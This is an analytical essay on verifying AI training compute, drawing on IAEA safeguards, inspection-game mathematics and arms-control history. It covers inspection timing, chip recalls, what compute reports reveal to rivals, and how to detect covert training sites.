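Epoch AI found, from 38 language models, that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, because developers have used bigger clusters to train bigger models. It expects runs to stop lengthening at about nine months, because beyond that a developer who started later, with better chips and algorithms, could overtake one still training. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that limit around 2027, though the estimate ranges from 2025 to 2029.

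A nine-month run on all of Colossus 2 would use about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP. It would pass 10^26 FLOP on the second day, and a notification two weeks later would leave the regulator more than eight months to act. Reports would come too late only for smaller runs that still exceed the threshold. These runs also matter, because algorithms improve and each year 10^26 FLOP can train a more capable model.

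### Warning, interruption and attribution

A verifier may want to know about a training run before it starts (warning), stop it while it is going on (interruption), or establish afterwards who trained what (attribution). These aims need different intervals.

Advance warning of a training run depends on reports, because the chips have not yet done any computing to measure. If developers report every quarter on their plans for the next six months, officials will hear in advance of any run planned at least three months ahead. If a company decides on a run only 30 days ahead, there is about a one in three chance that a quarterly report will fall between the decision and the start of the run; reports every two weeks would always include such a run.

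Short runs also need less planning. In September 2024, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied the world's largest data centre for a month, so the company would have had to schedule it well in advance. At Colossus 2, the same run could fit into a weekend between other jobs. A safer rule would require notice of each large run, for example 14 days before it starts. The wait would be about seven times as long as the run, but the developer could use the time to prepare the data and test the code. Such a rule would not reveal a run that the developer intends to hide.

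Officials can interrupt a training run only if they can detect it, decide what to do and stop it before it ends. Sensors that are read every second could help detect training within minutes. If officials then needed five days to question the company, rule out a false alarm and order a halt, a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would still have 24 days left. The same run on Colossus 2 would have ended three days before the order.

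For short runs, the two sides would have to agree on the response in advance. For example, a company might have to pause any run that the verifier challenges until the company explains what the run is for. At the earlier assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, a false alarm that stopped work at Colossus 2 would waste about $3 million an hour.

Stopping a run near its end also achieves little. If the verifier stops a run of 10^26 FLOP when it is 90% complete, the developer may still have a copy of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. By default, Shavit's random inspections are designed to detect a run within 30 days after it ends, which is too late to stop it. To catch a run earlier, he suggests setting the threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting chips on a rolling basis. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and the threshold a quarter of that, a run on Colossus 2 would pass the threshold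 after 12 hours and reach the limit 35 hours later. A weekly visit would have about a 21% chance of falling within those 35 hours, and the inspectors would still have to check the training record.

Attribution allows much longer intervals. A yearly audit can establish who trained a model if the developer must keep its logs and training records for at least a year.

The risk of being identified later may also deter a developer from starting a forbidden run. Deterrence is weaker if the developer can gain more from the model before the audit than it expects to lose afterwards. A state that wants a military advantage might accept being discovered a year later, but a company that needs government permission to operate probably wouldn't.

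### How the nuclear agency sets its deadlines

The IAEA bases its deadlines on "conversion time", its estimate of how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state already has all the necessary plants, has tested the processes and has finished the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the bomb.

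The table combines the detection goals in the agency's 2001 safeguards glossary with the conversion times in the IAEA's 2022 edition.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
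| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals help the agency decide how often to inspect. They apply to an amount that could be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The agency may allow longer times in a state where it has concluded there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

The monthly, quarterly and yearly goals apply to "abrupt" diversion, in which a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once. The agency also looks for "protracted" diversion, in which a state takes small amounts that add up over an accounting period. A secret training run can follow either pattern. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 193 days on 1% of Colossus 2's chips, so quarterly comparisons of the logged work with the available chip-hours would give two chances to find it before it ended. On the whole site, the run would take two days, and a quarterly comparison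 would almost always come too late to stop it.

Cochran (2005) criticizes the nuclear deadlines in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. He accepts the estimate of 7–10 days for metal and calculates that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He therefore finds it puzzling that the detection goal for this material is a month. A state could finish the parts weeks before the agency's deadline for detecting that the material was gone.

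Cochran also argues that both the conversion time and the one-month goal are far too short for diplomatic pressure to prevent a bomb. The agency's staff would not even have time to report to its board, and the board would not have time to report to the UN Security Council. He adds that limited resources and resistance from member states keep inspections less frequent than the goals imply. An AI inspectorate would have even less time for diplomacy, because the Security Council is unlikely to act within the two days that a training run can take.

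Nuclear safeguards are meant to provide assurance that no material has gone missing, as well as to detect diversion early. Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, reported wide disagreement about how timely safeguards need to be. Many member states were putting more weight on assurance than on deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. For assurance, a thorough yearly check may be more useful than a quick monthly one.

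The IAEA reaches a judgement on each state's nuclear programme roughly once a year, according to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026). States under its stricter agreements must also report formally once a year, but they can volunteer monthly or quarterly reports, which let the agency follow up sooner. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly volunteer summaries of their compute use, which would be easier to arrange than a treaty.

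### What would count as the finished weapon

To use the nuclear method, an AI inspectorate would have to decide which event corresponds to a finished bomb. It could choose the end of training, the model's first use inside the company, or its public release.

If it chose the end of training, the conversion time would be the length of the run, so the deadline would depend on the size of the site. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the agency's goals of one month, three months and one year would correspond to sites with about 96,000, 32,000 and 8,000 H100s. The deadline for Colossus 2 would have to be less than two days, which is shorter than the conversion time for plutonium metal.

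Internal use is the better deadline if the main danger is that a model will speed up AI research or act against its developer's intentions. It might not be much later than the end of training, because staff can start using the finished model immediately, or even try a copy saved during the run. Release matters most for misuse by the public, and it comes later. According to Epoch AI, weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's public announcement.

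This gap is the main reason to think a report after training can still be useful. The developer still has to test the model, usually train it further, and find enough chips to serve customers. If it notifies the regulator two weeks after training ends and four weeks before the planned release, the regulator has those four weeks to run its own tests and demand safeguards.

The counter-argument is that anyone with access to the weights can copy them as soon as they exist. At two bytes per weight, a model with 10^12 weights takes up two terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can transmit in under three minutes. Shavit warns that people could copy the weights without detection and run the model on consumer chips, because running a model requires much less communication between chips than training it. Running a model of this size would take more than 80 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes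 of memory each, a tiny fraction of the hardware needed to train it.

The nuclear comparison is also too optimistic because models can be copied. A state that has secretly diverted 8 kilograms of plutonium needs more plutonium for each further bomb, whereas a developer can make any number of copies of a model. If inspectors discover a secret model late and the developer agrees to delete it, they can't be sure every copy is gone.

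How much it matters if a report arrives after training ends depends on who is training the model. A company that obeys its regulator can keep the weights secure and delay the release, so a late report can still prevent most of the harm, unless someone steals the model. A rival state can keep a copy whatever it promises, so other states would need to stop the run well before it ends. If they learn of the run later, they can still prepare, for example by fixing software that the model might be able to attack.

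## Whether inspections should be predictable

Inspectors who can't visit often enough to meet such a deadline might do better to visit at unpredictable times. In a 1962 memorandum for RAND, a US research organisation, Dresher studied how an arms inspector should spread a limited number of inspections over a larger number of periods. Mathematicians call such problems inspection games, because each side picks its timing with the other's likely choice in mind. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys their later uses, including auditing and environmental surveillance.

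### One inspection in a year

Suppose a verifier can inspect a data centre once during the year and will also do a full check on 31 December. Either check always detects a violation that has already begun. The developer plans to start training in secret and continue as long as it can.

If the verifier announces an inspection for the middle of the year, the developer does best to start on 1 January or just after the inspectors leave. Either way, it has six months before it is discovered. Any other announced date is worse for the verifier. With an inspection at the end of March, for example, the developer could start on 1 April and have nine months.

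Picking the inspection date at random, with every day of the year equally likely, doesn't help. A developer who starts on 1 January still has six months on average before the inspection.

The verifier can do better by making some dates more likely than others. In *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982), Diamond derived the best random schedule against a violator who must choose a start date without seeing the inspections. If t is the date as a fraction of the year, the inspection date has probability density 1/(1 − t) from t = 0 to t = 1 − 1/e, which is about 0.632. The last possible inspection date is therefore 19 August.

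The expected delay for a developer who starts at time s, on or before that date, follows in four steps:

1. Without the inspection, the violation would last until the end of the year, a delay of 1 − s.
2. An inspection at a later time t ends the violation early and shortens the delay by 1 − t.
3. The average reduction is the integral of (1 − t) × 1/(1 − t) from s to 1 − 1/e, which is 1 − 1/e − s.
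4. The expected delay is (1 − s) − (1 − 1/e − s) = 1/e.

The start date cancels out, so the developer can expect 0.37 of a year, or 4.4 months, before the next check if it starts on any day up to 19 August. If it starts later, the check on 31 December comes in less than 4.4 months.

No schedule can improve on this result, because the violator can guarantee an expected delay of at least 1/e whatever date the inspector chooses. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2010), a study for the European Commission, also gives the violator's best strategy, which is to start on 1 January with a probability of 37% and otherwise pick a later date at random from a matching distribution.

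### A violator who can wait for the inspectors to leave

Now suppose the developer can see the inspection take place. If it starts on 1 January, its expected delay equals the average inspection date. If it waits and starts the evening after the inspectors leave, its expected delay is the average time left in the year. The two delays add up to one year, so the longer one is at least six months. An announced midyear inspection achieves six months, so randomizing the date cannot improve on it.

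Avenhaus and Krieger reach the same result. They note that it matches Avenhaus and Canty's 2005 result for the case where the inspector can also decide as the year goes on.

The table shows the longest expected delay that the developer can achieve against each schedule.

| Inspection date | Developer can't see the inspection | Developer can wait for it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, midyear | 6 months | 6 months |
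| Random, every day equally likely | 6 months | 6 months |
| Random, Diamond's schedule | 4.4 months | 7.6 months |

Diamond's schedule does badly against a developer who waits for the inspection to pass, because the inspection comes in mid-May on average, with most of the year still to come. Compared with a midyear inspection, the schedule gains 48 days if the developer can't see the inspection and loses 48 days if the developer can. So it is better on average only if the verifier thinks the developer probably can't see the inspection.

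If inspectors can't agree on which case applies, the mathematicians Avenhaus and Krieger recommend planning for a violator who waits. Inspectors can then announce the date, which Avenhaus and Krieger admit is surprising advice from a study of unannounced inspections.

### Which case fits a training run

A later book, *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), associates remote surveillance with inspections that the violator can't see, and site visits with inspections that it can. A data centre's staff have to let inspectors in, so they know when a visit has taken place.

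Although a large training run takes months to prepare, the developer can wait until the data and code are ready before choosing when to start. It can then use its chips for permitted work until the inspectors have left. It would have to start without waiting only if it were in a hurry, for example because a rival was ahead or its chip rental was about to expire. Site visits to detect secret training are therefore closer to the case in which surprise doesn't shorten the delay before detection.

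Automatic records are closer to unpredictable inspections. A developer can't tell in advance when a chip will save a snapshot, or which part of a continuous log the verifier will check, so it never has a period when it knows it won't be checked, as it might just after inspectors leave.

Another reason not to announce site visits is that a developer with a week's notice could save its model, load permitted work onto the chips and resume training afterwards. The calculations so far assume that an inspection always discovers a violation in progress. If hiding it this way succeeds half the time, the best date for an announced inspection is about 2 May, and the developer's expected delay rises from six months to eight. An unannounced inspection that leaves no time to prepare would keep the delay at six months, provided its average date is midyear. Notice matters less if the chips keep hashes in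 protected memory, as in Shavit's design, because the evidence stays there.

An inspection of AI hardware may already have been staged. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, whom US prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm during the inspection.

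Short notice would make this kind of staging harder unless the replicas were already in place. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to test whether the equipment works and to check the identities of the staff who show them around.

### Short-notice visits to nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors combine scheduled and surprise visits. In 2010, Avenhaus and Krieger described this arrangement for stores of spent reactor fuel in the EU. Inspectors checked the whole inventory once a year, and Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, visited every three months in between. The IAEA's inspectors joined some of these visits without saying in advance which ones, so the operator knew roughly when someone would come but not whether the IAEA would be there.

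There were few surprise visits. As Avenhaus and Krieger interpret the rule, each store had to have at least a 20% chance of one in a given year. The IAEA and Euratom gave no reason for choosing 20%. Germany had 16 stores and received four surprise visits a year, so at least 12 stores had none in a given year and depended on the scheduled checks. The EU's other states without nuclear weapons had so few stores that one visit per state a year was enough.

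Tying surprise visits to a quarterly timetable also removes much of their benefit. If the operator can't see the inspection, one random visit on any date reduces the expected delay to 4.4 months, while the best schedule with only three possible dates reduces it only to 5.5 months. However, visits on other dates would burden the operator, who would have to receive the two inspectorates separately.

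The same study compares frequent inspections with thorough ones. Each container of spent fuel has a seal, and inspectors check a random sample of the seals to see whether any are broken. In a store with 100 seals, one visit that checks 78 of them gives the same expected delay as two visits that check 39 each, about 6.8 months, if the operator can wait for inspectors to leave. The inspectors can then choose whichever is cheaper. The comparison assumes that only one seal is broken, so it doesn't apply to large training runs, which involve thousands of chips.

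### Requests to return randomly chosen chips

A verifier can also have chips sent to the inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald propose this to check whether exported AI chips have been smuggled to another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security would keep a register of chips and their owners, and draw serial numbers from it at random. The owner of each selected chip would have to send it to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within a set time, such as 24 to 48 hours. If the chip didn't arrive in time, or showed signs of tampering, the Bureau would investigate or inspect the site.

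The two-day deadline is part of the test, since an owner who had sent the chip abroad would struggle to get it back in time. Replicas and genuine chips with swapped serial numbers are still a risk, so embassy staff would need training to recognise them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where the smuggling risk is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. They rate the method as highly effective, but nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

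They expect the burden on owners to be small, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a developer with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year. Shavit's monthly inspections would require 758 chips a year from the same developer, so recalling them all would more than double the number of chips staff have to remove. A programme that only checked where chips were could inspect fewer.

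Inspectors can learn from a returned chip where it was, but not what it was computing. If the chip also stored hashes of the models it had trained, the inspectors could read them at the embassy. Frequent requests would also make it pointless for the developer to wait for a request to pass. If the verifier asks for a few random chips every day, the developer can't use today's request to predict which chips it will have to send tomorrow.

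### When surprise can replace frequency

If the developer can't see the inspections, a verifier can make fewer visits by making them a surprise. Two surprise visits on Diamond's schedule give an expected delay of 2.6 months, compared with three months for three announced visits. One surprise visit gives 4.4 months, only slightly longer than the four months for two announced visits.

However, surprise can cut the expected delay before discovery by at most half. A developer that knows the inspection dates can start just after one check and have the full gap before the next. If it doesn't know the dates and starts on a random day, the next check will come, on average, at least half an average gap later, and exactly half if the gaps are equal. A verifier that needs to cut the delay from six months to one week therefore has to check more often.

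Some delays can also be much longer than the average. Under Diamond's schedule, if a developer starts a violation on 26 May, there is a 51% chance that the inspection has already taken place, in which case the violation goes undetected for about seven months. With an announced midyear inspection, the delay is never more than six months, so this is the safer choice for a verifier that must detect violations within that time.

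Surprise visits are more valuable when a run could otherwise fit between two inspections. Suppose a run takes one month and the verifier can make six visits a year, each of which exposes any run in progress that month. If the visits are announced and take place every second month, the developer can train in a free month with no risk of being caught. If the verifier picks six of the twelve months at random, the developer has a 50% chance of being caught.

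A developer can't improve these odds by watching the inspectors. The situation is a simplified version of Dresher's problem in which the developer is certain to train once during the year. It is like turning over a shuffled pack with equal numbers of red cards (months with an inspection) and black cards (months without one), and trying to stop just before a black card. If several red cards have come up, the next is more likely to be black, but the player may see several black cards first instead. Over many games, every rule for when to stop wins half the time. Waiting therefore doesn't help a developer who needs only one month without an inspection, though it does help one who wants a long period without them.

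The chance of being caught also affects whether the developer will try to break the rules. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that leads the inspected side to obey the rules. With a 50% chance of being caught, a developer who cares only about the average result will obey if the penalty is larger than the gain from an undetected run.

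A run of 10^26 FLOP at Colossus 2 takes 1.9 days, and a year contains about 190 such periods. Six random visits would catch the run in progress only about 3% of the time, so the penalty would have to exceed 30 times the gain. To restore the 50% chance, the verifier would need about 95 visits a year, or roughly one every four days. Surprise visits can therefore replace more frequent ones for runs that last weeks or months, but for runs of a few days the verifier needs either continuous records or evidence that stays on the chips until the next visit.

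## What frequent monitoring reveals to rivals

A verifier who visits every four days, or who records everything the chips do, also learns a lot about lawful work. Companies and states may refuse frequent checks for that reason, even if the checks cost them nothing. They have much to protect besides code and weights. For example, a company's rivals would like to know when its next model is coming out, and they could often work that out from a series of compute figures.

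### A launch date in the fortnightly figures

Suppose the company with 500,000 H100-equivalents publishes how it divides its compute every two weeks, and reports these shares over a year:

| Weeks | Capabilities research | Safety and other research | Customers | Idle | What the company is doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 45% | 5% | 30% | 20% | Installing new chips |
| 5–12 | 60% | 5% | 30% | 5% | Training a model on them |
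| 13–18 | 45% | 15% | 30% | 10% | Testing the model |
| 19–52 | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% | Selling access to it |
| Whole year | 47% | 6% | 40% | 7% | |

The company doesn't publish the last column, but a rival can guess most of it. In week 5, 15% of the compute moves from idle to capabilities research, so about 75,000 chips have probably started a training run. In eight weeks at 40% utilisation, those chips would perform about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the rival can estimate the size of the run. In week 13 the capabilities share falls and the safety share triples, so training has probably ended and testing has begun.

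If the company took six weeks to test its previous model, the rival can expect a launch at the start of week 19. If each figure comes out a week after the fortnight ends, the rival has three weeks' warning, enough to bring forward a launch of its own. The annual totals don't reveal this timing, and they come out months after the launch.

Real figures would be harder to interpret. If the capabilities share normally varies with a standard deviation of five percentage points, as assumed earlier, a rise of 15 points stands out, but a run on 25,000 chips would raise the share by only five points. The rival also needs a record of earlier launches for comparison, so it can learn more from the figures as the series gets longer.

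A breakdown of computing power by site would show where the chips are and which are being used for training. A hacker who wanted to steal the model would then know where the finished weights were and roughly when they were ready.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in War on the Rocks, describes a similar danger between states. Daley thinks a rival could use a series of summary reports to infer how often a laboratory runs experiments, and use outages to infer how reliable a country's chips are. Power use, satellite images and hiring would provide further evidence. States also have to consider what a rival could learn from stored data in ten years with better software. Daley gives no measurements to support these claims, and there seems to be no published test of how accurately anyone can predict a launch from real compute reports.

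### Three inspections or seven

Daley begins with a dispute from early 1963, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year and the United States asked for seven. Each visit would give some assurance that the Soviet Union was keeping its word, but it would also give the inspectors a chance to spy.

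In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, the British prime minister calculated the odds that inspectors would visit the site of a secret nuclear test. He assumed about 25 unexplained tremors a year. If one is a secret test and inspectors choose at random, they have a 12% chance of visiting it with three inspections and a 28% chance with seven. If three are secret tests, the chances of visiting at least one rise to 33% and 65%. The four extra inspections therefore roughly double the chance of finding a secret test.

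Seven visits would have shown inspectors more of the Soviet Union than three, because each could be to a different place. Macmillan nevertheless found it hard to see how three could be safe for the country if seven were not. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy acknowledged that a suspicious tremor might occur near a secret defence site, and he offered any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on their way there.

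The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not persuaded, and in July he withdrew the offer of inspections. He compared the American assurances to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon, according to the US negotiator's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

The deadlock had causes besides fear of spying. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had hinted at accepting two to four visits, but Kennedy wrote in his letter that the negotiator had mentioned only eight to ten. In 1962, the US ambassador in Moscow reported that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but probably cared more about concealing his relative weakness (Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*). A country with fewer working chips than its rivals believe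 it has might likewise refuse frequent compute reports to conceal its weakness.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley's main claim is that progress on one verification problem can worsen another. He imagines an agreement in which the US and China notify each other of large training runs. Each side fears spying, so it limits what the other can see. Opponents of the agreement use the resulting doubts about compliance to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis speeds up this cycle, because a verifier who can detect more cheating from the same data can also infer more secrets from it.

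Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, provide a model of the basic conflict. An agreement has to meet two conditions:

- The monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that the inspected state prefers to comply.
- The monitoring must not give the other side so large a military advantage that it prefers to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

If no amount of access meets both conditions, the states can't reach an agreement, even one that would leave both better off.

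Iraq in the 1990s fits Daley's account well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but inspectors could confirm this only by visiting places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the visits, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

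In two of Coe and Vaynman's Cold War cases, however, countries found ways to check compliance while revealing less to each other. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks later succeeded because satellites had improved enough for each side to check the other from outside. In the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on medium-range missiles, then realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type, but nothing about the design of other missiles. The Americans accepted this system even though they understood that it could miss some violations.

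So Daley is right that better monitoring can make agreement harder, but it doesn't have to. The sensor was used to answer one agreed question. A long series of compute figures is riskier to share, because whoever holds it can keep searching it for answers to new questions.

Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side can check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers the approach unproven against a hostile state.

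### Ways to reveal less

The table compares several methods using the training run that began in week 5 of the invented series.

| Method | When rivals can tell that the run has started | Cost in delay or confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Figures published a week after each fortnight | End of week 7 | None beyond the normal wait |
| Figures published 12 weeks after each fortnight | End of week 18, just before the launch | The public waits 11 weeks longer |
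| Quarterly averages, published a week later | End of week 14, without exact dates | Seven weeks longer for this run; short bursts may disappear |
| Fortnightly figures sent only to a regulator | Only if someone leaks them | No delay, but outsiders have to trust the regulator |
| Hashes of the figures, opened on challenge | Only if they see the figures for those weeks | No evidence until someone makes a challenge |
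| Analysis in a sealed facility | Never, if the verifier asks the right question | Both sides have to build and trust the facility |
| Chip readings every second | Within minutes, if they can see the readings | No delay, but the readings don't identify the model |

Publishing computing figures only after a model launches prevents them from revealing its launch date early. The old figures would still show how long the company took to test the model, say six weeks. A rival who learned from another source that the next training run had ended could use that to estimate the next launch date. A regulator could receive the figures immediately and publish them later.

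Several companies could also publish a combined figure. With five companies of equal size, the 15-point rise at one company would raise the combined figure by three points, not much more than its normal variation of about two points. But a violation would be just as hard to see. Each company can subtract its own share from the total, so with only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly.

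If only a regulator receives the reports, a spy can learn every company's plans by breaking into one place. Rival states would need an international body that they both trust. Coe and Vaynman note that a state may doubt whether such a body would report the other side's cheating, or fear that the other side will infiltrate it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

The company can commit to each figure by hashing it, and show the figure only if the verifier asks. It has to add a random number before hashing, because a rival could otherwise hash every percentage from 0 to 100 to find the match. Hashes don't help much with a short series, because the verifier has to open a large share of the figures to check them reliably. If one of 26 fortnightly figures is false, a verifier that opens two has only an 8% chance of finding it, and has to open half of them for a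 50% chance.

Hashes protect secrets much better when there are many small records. As calculated earlier, 300 random checks would probably expose a developer with 1% false records, yet they show the verifier only 0.03% of a million records. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check that a company answered a customer with the promised model. The company commits to a record of the model's intermediate calculations, then reveals a few entries along random paths from the answer back to the input. This method is much faster than a full cryptographic proof, but it covers inference rather than training.

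A sealed facility could check far more without showing anyone the records. Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They think checks on AI development could be possible within a few years if states make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues still list building such facilities and tamper-proof server casings among the open problems.

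Even if a facility is perfectly sealed, the answers to a verifier's questions can reveal its training schedule. Suppose the verifier asks every fortnight whether a run above 10^26 FLOP is in progress. If the answer changes to yes in week 5 and back to no in week 13, it reveals when the run started and ended. If the verifier instead asks whether the chips did only what the rules allow, the answer for an honest developer is always yes, so it doesn't reveal the schedule.

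The second question suits a ban or a cap, but not the agreement Daley imagines, because the two states in it want warning of each other's large runs and have agreed to share the date and size of each one. They can still keep a run's code, weights and purpose secret.

Readings of power and memory use contain no code, but they reveal the training schedule more clearly than any other monitoring data. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could usually recognise training from 30 seconds of readings, and a rival with the same readings could do so too. To prevent this, the verifier would have to keep the readings secret or analyse them on site and pass on only the results.

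### How long each secret matters

Trade secrets about timing lose their value quickly, so companies can protect them by delaying disclosure by a few months. Figures that showed a change in research strategy, such as moving half the experiments to a new method, would need a longer delay because a rival could still copy the idea a year later. Reporting these figures in broad categories would protect companies better, although auditors would need the details.

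States worry about revealing facts that change slowly. Daley's examples are how quickly a country can bring its compute together for one purpose, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. Delaying reports gives little protection, because last year's figures are still useful to a rival. Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because its military stocks were dangerously low, and it feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise of protection if the French found out. A state with a similar weakness to hide would want the verifier to learn only whether it was complying.

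A single disclosure can endanger a site's physical safety. The largest data centres are already easy to find, but an inspector inside one could also learn where its power and cooling systems are most vulnerable. That information stays useful to an attacker until the owner rebuilds the site, whether inspectors come once or every week. Coe and Vaynman suggest that the nuclear agreement with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases because inspectors at the bases might have gathered information for an attack. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors see less of those sites.

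### Frequent figures or rare inspections

In 1951, the CIA warned that more frequent, thorough and unrestricted inspections would make it harder for the Soviet Union to hide weapons but would also expose more American secrets. In data centres, frequent reports and thorough inspections expose different things. A year of fortnightly reports on shares of computing power, rounded to the nearest percent, takes up about 100 bytes, which is too little to contain a model but enough to show the training schedule. In the worst case, a single thorough inspection could let someone copy all of a model's weights.

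Frequent reporting therefore almost certainly causes a small loss, while a thorough inspection carries a small risk of a very large one. A second inspection of the same building also usually teaches a spy less than the first, whereas each new figure makes the series more useful to rivals. A company that worries mainly about revealing its launch dates may prefer a confidential yearly audit to fortnightly publication, while a state that worries about theft or attack may prefer to share the figures.

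Neither light nor intensive monitoring has suited all rivals in past arms control. In a later book on arms control, Vaynman finds that in times of political uncertainty, states that had relied on informal understandings chose lightly monitored agreements, while those that had expected deception chose intensive verification. The United States and China seem closer to the states that expected deception, so frequently reported figures alone would probably not satisfy them.

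They could borrow an idea from the 1963 talks, in which neutral countries suggested setting a quota of inspections for several years instead of one, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Macmillan likewise proposed carrying unused visits over to the next year, partly because a cheat could otherwise wait until the inspectors had used up their quota. With 12 thorough inspections of data centres over four years, a verifier could rely mostly on sealed checks and save the visits for results that look wrong. An honest state might then go a year or more without a thorough inspection, while a state under suspicion could receive several in a month.

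## Covert training outside the monitored chips

Those 12 inspections would cover only data centres that the inspectors know about, and random sampling can't reach unregistered chips. In Shavit's formula, the chance that one inspection exposes a training run on such chips is zero, so more inspections make no difference. Reading meters more often doesn't help either, because these chips have no meters.

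### Declared uses, known sites and hidden sites

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's work into checking declared uses of compute, accounting for all other computing at known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

Most methods in the earlier sections deal with declared uses. At known data centres, a power meter can help to reveal undeclared ones. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) detected at least 96% of simulated training runs at a site that had declared only inference, when the operator didn't try to hide them.

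Known sites may contain more undeclared compute than hidden ones. If the accounting leaves 5% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents unexplained, the gap is one million, more than the best estimate of the number smuggled into China. That gap would be spread over many owners, but 5% of Colossus 2 alone is 75,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 39 days.

Hidden sites are the hardest of the three. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus mostly on chips already under control. It argues that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, finding hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to fail, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

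### Finding chips and sites

A stock count compares the chips a company has bought with the chips at its sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but that NVIDIA found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. Nobody has proved in court that the other 50,000 or so went to China, but investigators can use the gap as a starting point.

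Counting chips works much less well worldwide. Using Epoch AI's records, Koopmanschap and Barten can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect further work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. But according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, one correction in April 2026 removed about a million H100-equivalents from its estimate of the world total. An error of that size could conceal the entire smuggled stock, so a verifier needs a register of serial numbers as well as totals.

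Customs records can also help detect missing chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes this gap as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such figures show that chips have probably moved, but they don't show where the chips are now.

Once a chip is on the register, the verifier can check its location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and a network of servers $2.5–12.5 million a year. The check can run many times a day, but it can't locate unregistered chips or chips that are offline, such as those stored in a warehouse.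 Avellar and Grunewald would use it as a first alarm, followed by a video check or a visit.

Analysts can look for unknown sites by searching satellite images for the large cooling systems that data centres need. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that this works reliably for sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on one study, in which an image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. They think it would be difficult for an owner to deliberately hide even 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule it out.

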